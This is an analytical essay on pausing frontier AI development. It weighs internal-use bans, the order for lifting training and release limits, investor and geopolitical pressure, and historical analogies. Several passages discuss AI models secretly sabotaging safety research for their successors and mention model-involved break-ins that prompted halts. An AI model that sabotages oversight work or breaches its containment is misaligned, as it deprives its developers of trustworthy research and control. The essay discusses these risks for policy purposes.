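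But even with access, auditors would lack a scientific standard to apply, because nobody has developed one yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had kept a model inside a particular research environment, but would find it much harder to confirm that the model was trustworthy there.

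### Whether to block internal use

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has proposed strict limits on internal use for models that reach a certain level. The limits would stay in place until the company had made a positive case that internal use was safe. Hubinger's forum post, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, is about AI that secretly undermines the work people give it. The danger is greatest in safety research, because a company might trust the results when it builds the next model.

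Hubinger had in mind a level of ability well beyond what Anthropic's sabotage tests measured at the time, and he called the post very rough initial thoughts. He was therefore arguing for blocking internal use of some future models, and his argument doesn't necessarily apply to every model that a company has trained but not released.

One reply was that no sensible company would agree to stop using its best model for coding and everyday tasks, because it would lose far too much. On this view, a company should treat the model like an outside contractor, limiting its access and checking its work closely. Hubinger's restrictions could end once there was a safety case, which partly answers the objection. But they could last a very long time if Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerous model.

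The other reply is that safety research needs the best models. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. Its experience with its long-running model supports a narrower claim, that people need to use a model to discover how it fails. There is less evidence that stronger models are already making safety research much faster. OpenAI's count of workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, but the company attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.

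The two sides disagree less if the rule distinguishes between kinds of work. A company needs access to a model to study its flaws, but can do this without acting on the model's advice. Letting the model design the safety training for its successor is much riskier, because subtle sabotage could pass as an honest mistake. Work with results that people can check independently, such as finding a software flaw, carries a risk somewhere in between. A company could therefore allow tests and some checkable work early, while keeping the model out of research on its successor.

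AI Futures Notes accepts that internal use can help a company assess a model's alignment, but would prefer that the model be used in lower-stakes settings before it does AI research. For models that can nearly or fully automate such research, it favors releasing them to the public first. Willison suggests a more extreme version, in which the company with the top-ranked model could not use it for frontier AI research but everyone else could. Competitors would then catch up, but the leading company would have little reason to agree and could still make progress with its older models.

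Those older models are a problem for any rule that covers only the newest one. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on August 7, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but the amount used for other models rose 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI reports that researchers found other uses for the chips this freed.

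A ban on internal use of one new model would reduce the risks from that model but might not slow research much. To gain time, the rule would also have to limit how researchers use their other models and computing power. An exception for safety research would need similar limits, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably during long tasks can also make it a better AI researcher.

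## Which order invites pressure to go further

Whichever part of a halt is lifted first, the training limit or the ban on release, someone has to keep the other in place despite pressure from investors, staff and rivals to lift it.

### Where the pressure comes from

Releasing a withheld model brings in revenue and users. A company with growing sales can wait longer before it trains the next model, so release may relieve the pressure to resume training. But the company can also spend the revenue on chips, and a successful product makes it easier to raise money for a bigger training run. The relief probably lasts only until a rival sells something clearly better, because a company under a training limit has few ways to respond.

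Release can bring that moment closer, because it lets rivals distil the model. Willison reports that in July Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". A training limit partly has the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse methods to steal.

If training resumes first, the company pays for models that earn nothing. Suppose it finishes a new model every three months, and each would add $100 million a month to sales compared with the model before it. After a year the company has four unreleased models and has given up $1.8 billion in sales. After two years it has given up $8.4 billion, so doubling the wait more than quadruples the lost sales.

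A company under a training limit also loses the sales it would have made from stronger models, so the total loss might be similar. But a company with a finished model could start selling it within days of a decision to do so, while one with no new model would first have to spend months training it, and somebody could object during that time. Resuming training first therefore creates the more immediate temptation to go further.

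It also matters which step the company is tempted to take next. If it releases the withheld models first, that step is new training, which may be more dangerous than a release. If it resumes training first, the next step is a release, but of a model stronger than any that existed when the halt began.

Concern for safety, and not only profit, can push a company to keep training. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company's practices spread to its competitors, and says this works better when the company is in the lead. He acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. On this view, a company that cares about safety has a reason to end a training limit before it loses its lead.

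### What delay costs, and what investors thought of it

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic joined the stock market on November 19 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Public shareholders who invested for rapid growth are unlikely to accept expensive chips sitting idle for long.

A training limit doesn't have to leave computing power idle. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, 7% of computing power is already idle and 64% goes to capability research. If that research simply stopped, the idle share would rise to 71%. In their reallocated version it stays at 7%, because customers take most of the freed capacity and safeguard classifiers and other research each grow from 4% to 11%. This works only if customers want that much more service. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting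 new Pro subscribers because demand for Astra had outrun its computing power, which suggests that they might, at least after a popular release.

The companies have been vaguer about how far their delays set them back. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Amodei, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a delay that postponed everything by six weeks would erase half its lead. But Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later, which suggests that the company would lose less ground than the six-week figure implies.

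A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be part of a natural cycle, with Anthropic using the time to post-train models it had already pretrained. Another replied that after such a public statement, an insider would probably blow the whistle if the company were using a pause as cover to race ahead.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, according to a South Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, more than twice what it had raised eleven days earlier.

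Not all of the $190 billion gain can be read as approval of the delay. The shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, so some buyers were looking for a bargain. AI shares rose generally that day, with Alphabet up 7.4%, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The reaction is evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any delay, but it can't show what they would do after a year without a new model.

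Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. The price rise is a partial counterexample, since caution was also profitable that day. But a pause that benefits a company doesn't test its restraint. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, makes the related point that pacing may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

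The pretraining delay alone would have left Anthropic free to release its existing models first. But *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists another voluntary step, a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve. Pretraining can start as early as January, while release depends on the classifiers. If they aren't ready by then, Anthropic will be training a new model while finished ones wait, and pressure from shareholders may be harder to resist.

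OpenAI may already have been in that position briefly. In late September it cancelled a release over safety concerns, which *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists among the company's setbacks. OpenAI resumed frontier training within days, on October 1. It could evidently restart training without also rescheduling the cancelled release, though it already had a strong product, Astra, on sale.

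### Rivals

Companies usually justify not stopping by saying that others would continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two companies would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

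The halts of 2026 were too short to show which order invites more pressure to go further. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, when Anthropic had probably not yet reopened all of its higher-risk training environments. But Anthropic had already resumed most of its reinforcement learning by then, so Astra's release can't explain why it resumed.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped that companies could escape the dilemma by slowing down together. He argued that coordination would let them take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. He also warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

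Whether an agreement holds depends partly on whether the parties can detect cheating. A ban on release is easy to check because a company can't secretly sell a model to the public, but a company could break a training limit for months before outsiders noticed. So although resuming training first creates the stronger temptation, rivals can more easily trust each other to resist it. If releases resumed first, each company would need auditors inside the others, or would have to rely on employees to report a secret training run, which many of them would know about.

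Competition with China raises the same problem between governments. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without losing its lead. In Parrack's slowdown, AI research runs below full speed while companies keep deploying AI, which is closer to releasing withheld models first than to resuming training first.

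Part of the argument is that haste has already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release. A steadier pace that avoided such mistakes might be no slower overall. That is plausible, but it assumes that speed caused the mistakes, and OpenAI's delays may have helped Anthropic.

Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if China can take it by stealing model weights, copying research secrets or distilling American models, and that the companies are not on course to protect themselves against a government. Slower research would leave time to improve security. But distillation depends on access to released models, so China could still distill the models that stay on sale unless the companies find other ways to prevent it.

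Most of the argument depends on computing power. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, and a leading US lab has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the US lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5) when the two labs' models are equally good. The US lab could therefore give up much of its research computing and still keep up.

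Parrack's claim holds for moderate limits on capability research, but a cap as tight as 15% of a lab's computing power would slowly use up the American lead of a few months. If a Chinese lab put 64% of its computing power into capability research, like Larsen and Dean's example company, a US lab with 3.5 times as much computing power could match it with about 18% of its own. Under a 15% cap, the US lab would have about 82% as much research computing as the Chinese lab, and by the square-root rule its research would be about 9% slower.

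Parrack adds that computing power can be used to deploy AI as well as to improve it. Suppose China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three US companies each used half a unit on separate research, the United States would have 7.5 units left, a ratio of 15 to 1, which hardly changes the conclusion.

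The objections Parrack considers are more serious than the arithmetic. China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs apart, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind. The first is a problem for any plan based on national totals, because nine units divided among competitors who guard their methods are worth less than nine units in one project.

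Even if Parrack is right, a national lead doesn't protect a company from domestic competitors. America's lead over China is little comfort to Anthropic if OpenAI is about to overtake it. The argument therefore gives governments a reason to limit every American company, but it does less to help a single company keep a limit it has set for itself.

### Employees, voters and politicians

Pressure can also favour restraint. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists. A day later Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reported 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. Willison later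 saw 1,324 signatories.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which may explain why so many executives could sign.

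The letter concerns development, so its signers would presumably worry more about training restarting too early than about the sale of an old model. They have influence because they are hard to replace. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that some employees were breaking ranks and that one of them, Coxon, urged other lab researchers to follow. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to disclose their risks to investors before going public. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic faced outside criticism too, with the November delay coming amid mounting complaints from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally.

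Public opinion appears to favour caution. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing it as fast as possible. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, and its question didn't separate training from release, so it doesn't show which order the public would prefer. Voters may find it easier to demand a ban on a chatbot, because they see products, than on a training run they have never heard of.

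Politicians are divided. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes how, when Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of several other AI companies agreed within hours, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Parekh also reports that in the midterm elections Democrats won both houses of Congress and several candidates for governor won after promising tougher rules for data centres. But any federal law still needs the president's signature, and people who vote against a data centre may be concerned about electricity bills rather than AI.

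Parekh also explains that chip investors should care which kind of limit Congress chooses, because a cap on computing power would reduce demand for chips directly, while a rule that blocks models above a certain capability would not. This seems right for a cap on a company's total computing power. If the cap applied only to research and customers used the rest, as in Larsen and Dean's example, chipmakers would have much less to lose.

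Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, predicts in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that frightened politicians without a clever way to slow AI will use a blunt one. His examples include shutting down a lab or two, banning the deployment of new models, and directing all computing power to outside customers. A deployment ban would still allow training, while a requirement to serve customers would come close to releasing models first. A government could therefore choose a sequence by accident, because one measure was easier to announce.

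Leicht would prepare three tools and use them in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it continues, and speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game. Supporters of input limits include people who mainly want better products. Leicht mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move computing power from research to customers, which cynics might attribute to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Releasing first could attract similar allies, but they might lose interest in the training limit once they had the products.

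Leicht is more hostile to a full stop. In his earlier essay, *Press Play To Continue*, he argues that AI development currently has three lucky features: computing power is barely ahead of what the best methods can use, several private companies share the lead, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause disrupted these conditions, development might resume later under worse ones. This objection is strongest against a moratorium on data centres, which could ruin the companies. It is weaker against releasing withheld models first, because sales would continue and the same companies would probably still exist when training resumed. Leicht's argument mostly leaves out that a pause is also supposed to give people time to improve those conditions.

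His political warning applies more directly. Leicht thinks only a broad coalition could pass a pause, made up of people worried about jobs, the environment, wealthy technology companies and extinction. Those worried about extinction would be among the weakest when the others negotiated the details. He expects they might get "deployment frictions" but not limits on internal development. This would amount to resuming training first, with internal use allowed, though many supporters of the pause would have wanted the opposite.

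### The 737 MAX

The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX is a useful test of whether a ban on release can last while finished products accumulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing kept building it for about ten months, at a reduced rate of 42 a month, and had about 400 in storage by mid-December.

Boeing pressed for an early return. It had told investors and airlines to expect approval before the end of 2019. That December the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, met Boeing's chief executive, and the agency told Congress that it thought Boeing's schedule was unrealistic. The FAA was also concerned about a perception that Boeing had designed some of its public statements to force the agency to act faster.

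The FAA did not give way, and the stock of unsold aircraft led Boeing to stop production in January 2020. Boeing restarted production at a low rate on May 27, 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding order almost six months later, on November 18, when about 450 finished aircraft were waiting. It also decided to certify each new aircraft itself, a job it had normally delegated to Boeing.

The months before January 2020 are the better test, because airlines wanted the aircraft then. By May the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel and many customers were happy to wait, whereas demand for AI has not collapsed.

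The AI case also differs from Boeing's in two ways that make it harder. The FAA had legal power over every delivery and earned nothing from sales, while the companies that halted in 2026 decided for themselves when to restart. The expense of storing hundreds of aircraft also gave Boeing a reason to stop making them, whereas an AI company can store models for almost nothing and could keep training for years without running out of space.

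Boeing was under more pressure in one respect, because each of its 400 stored aircraft had its own value and most had a buyer. An AI company with four unreleased models would mainly want to sell the newest, since the models mostly compete with one another. But Boeing was building more of the same type of aircraft, with a known fault and a planned repair. An AI company that resumes training makes something new each time, so no single repair would settle whether all its unreleased models were safe to release.

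### Recombinant DNA

Biologists kept the second half of a halt, the ban on release, in place for much longer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms. On June 23, 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that let most of this research proceed in laboratories, with stricter containment for riskier work. The guidelines prohibited a few activities, including deliberately releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

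The ban weakened gradually. A revision in 1978 let the NIH director make exceptions, and in 1983 the director approved a field test of bacteria that scientists had altered to reduce frost damage to crops. Opponents sued, and a federal judge blocked the test in 1984. An appeals court agreed in 1985 that NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed such bacteria on a California strawberry plot in April 1987, nearly eleven years after the guidelines. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the company for having earlier injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission.

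So the restriction held against pressure, but with help from the courts. The industry could also earn money without releasing its organisms. In 1982, for example, US regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in closed tanks. An AI company might similarly sell drug designs or software repairs produced by an unreleased model. That would reduce the pressure to release the model, but only if the company could use it internally.

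Nobody can recall a living organism once it is released, so releasing one is more like publishing a model's weights than hosting a model. This gave regulators an unusually strong reason to wait. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, and private companies followed them voluntarily, so research was less tightly restricted than training would be under a modern limit.

The largest difference is what people learned after research resumed. Years of laboratory work made biologists less worried about most recombinant organisms, and NIH relaxed its containment rules several times. The bacteria did not design the next experiment or try to escape. At OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, internal work with stronger models produced some reassuring test results, but also the break-ins that led the companies to stop.
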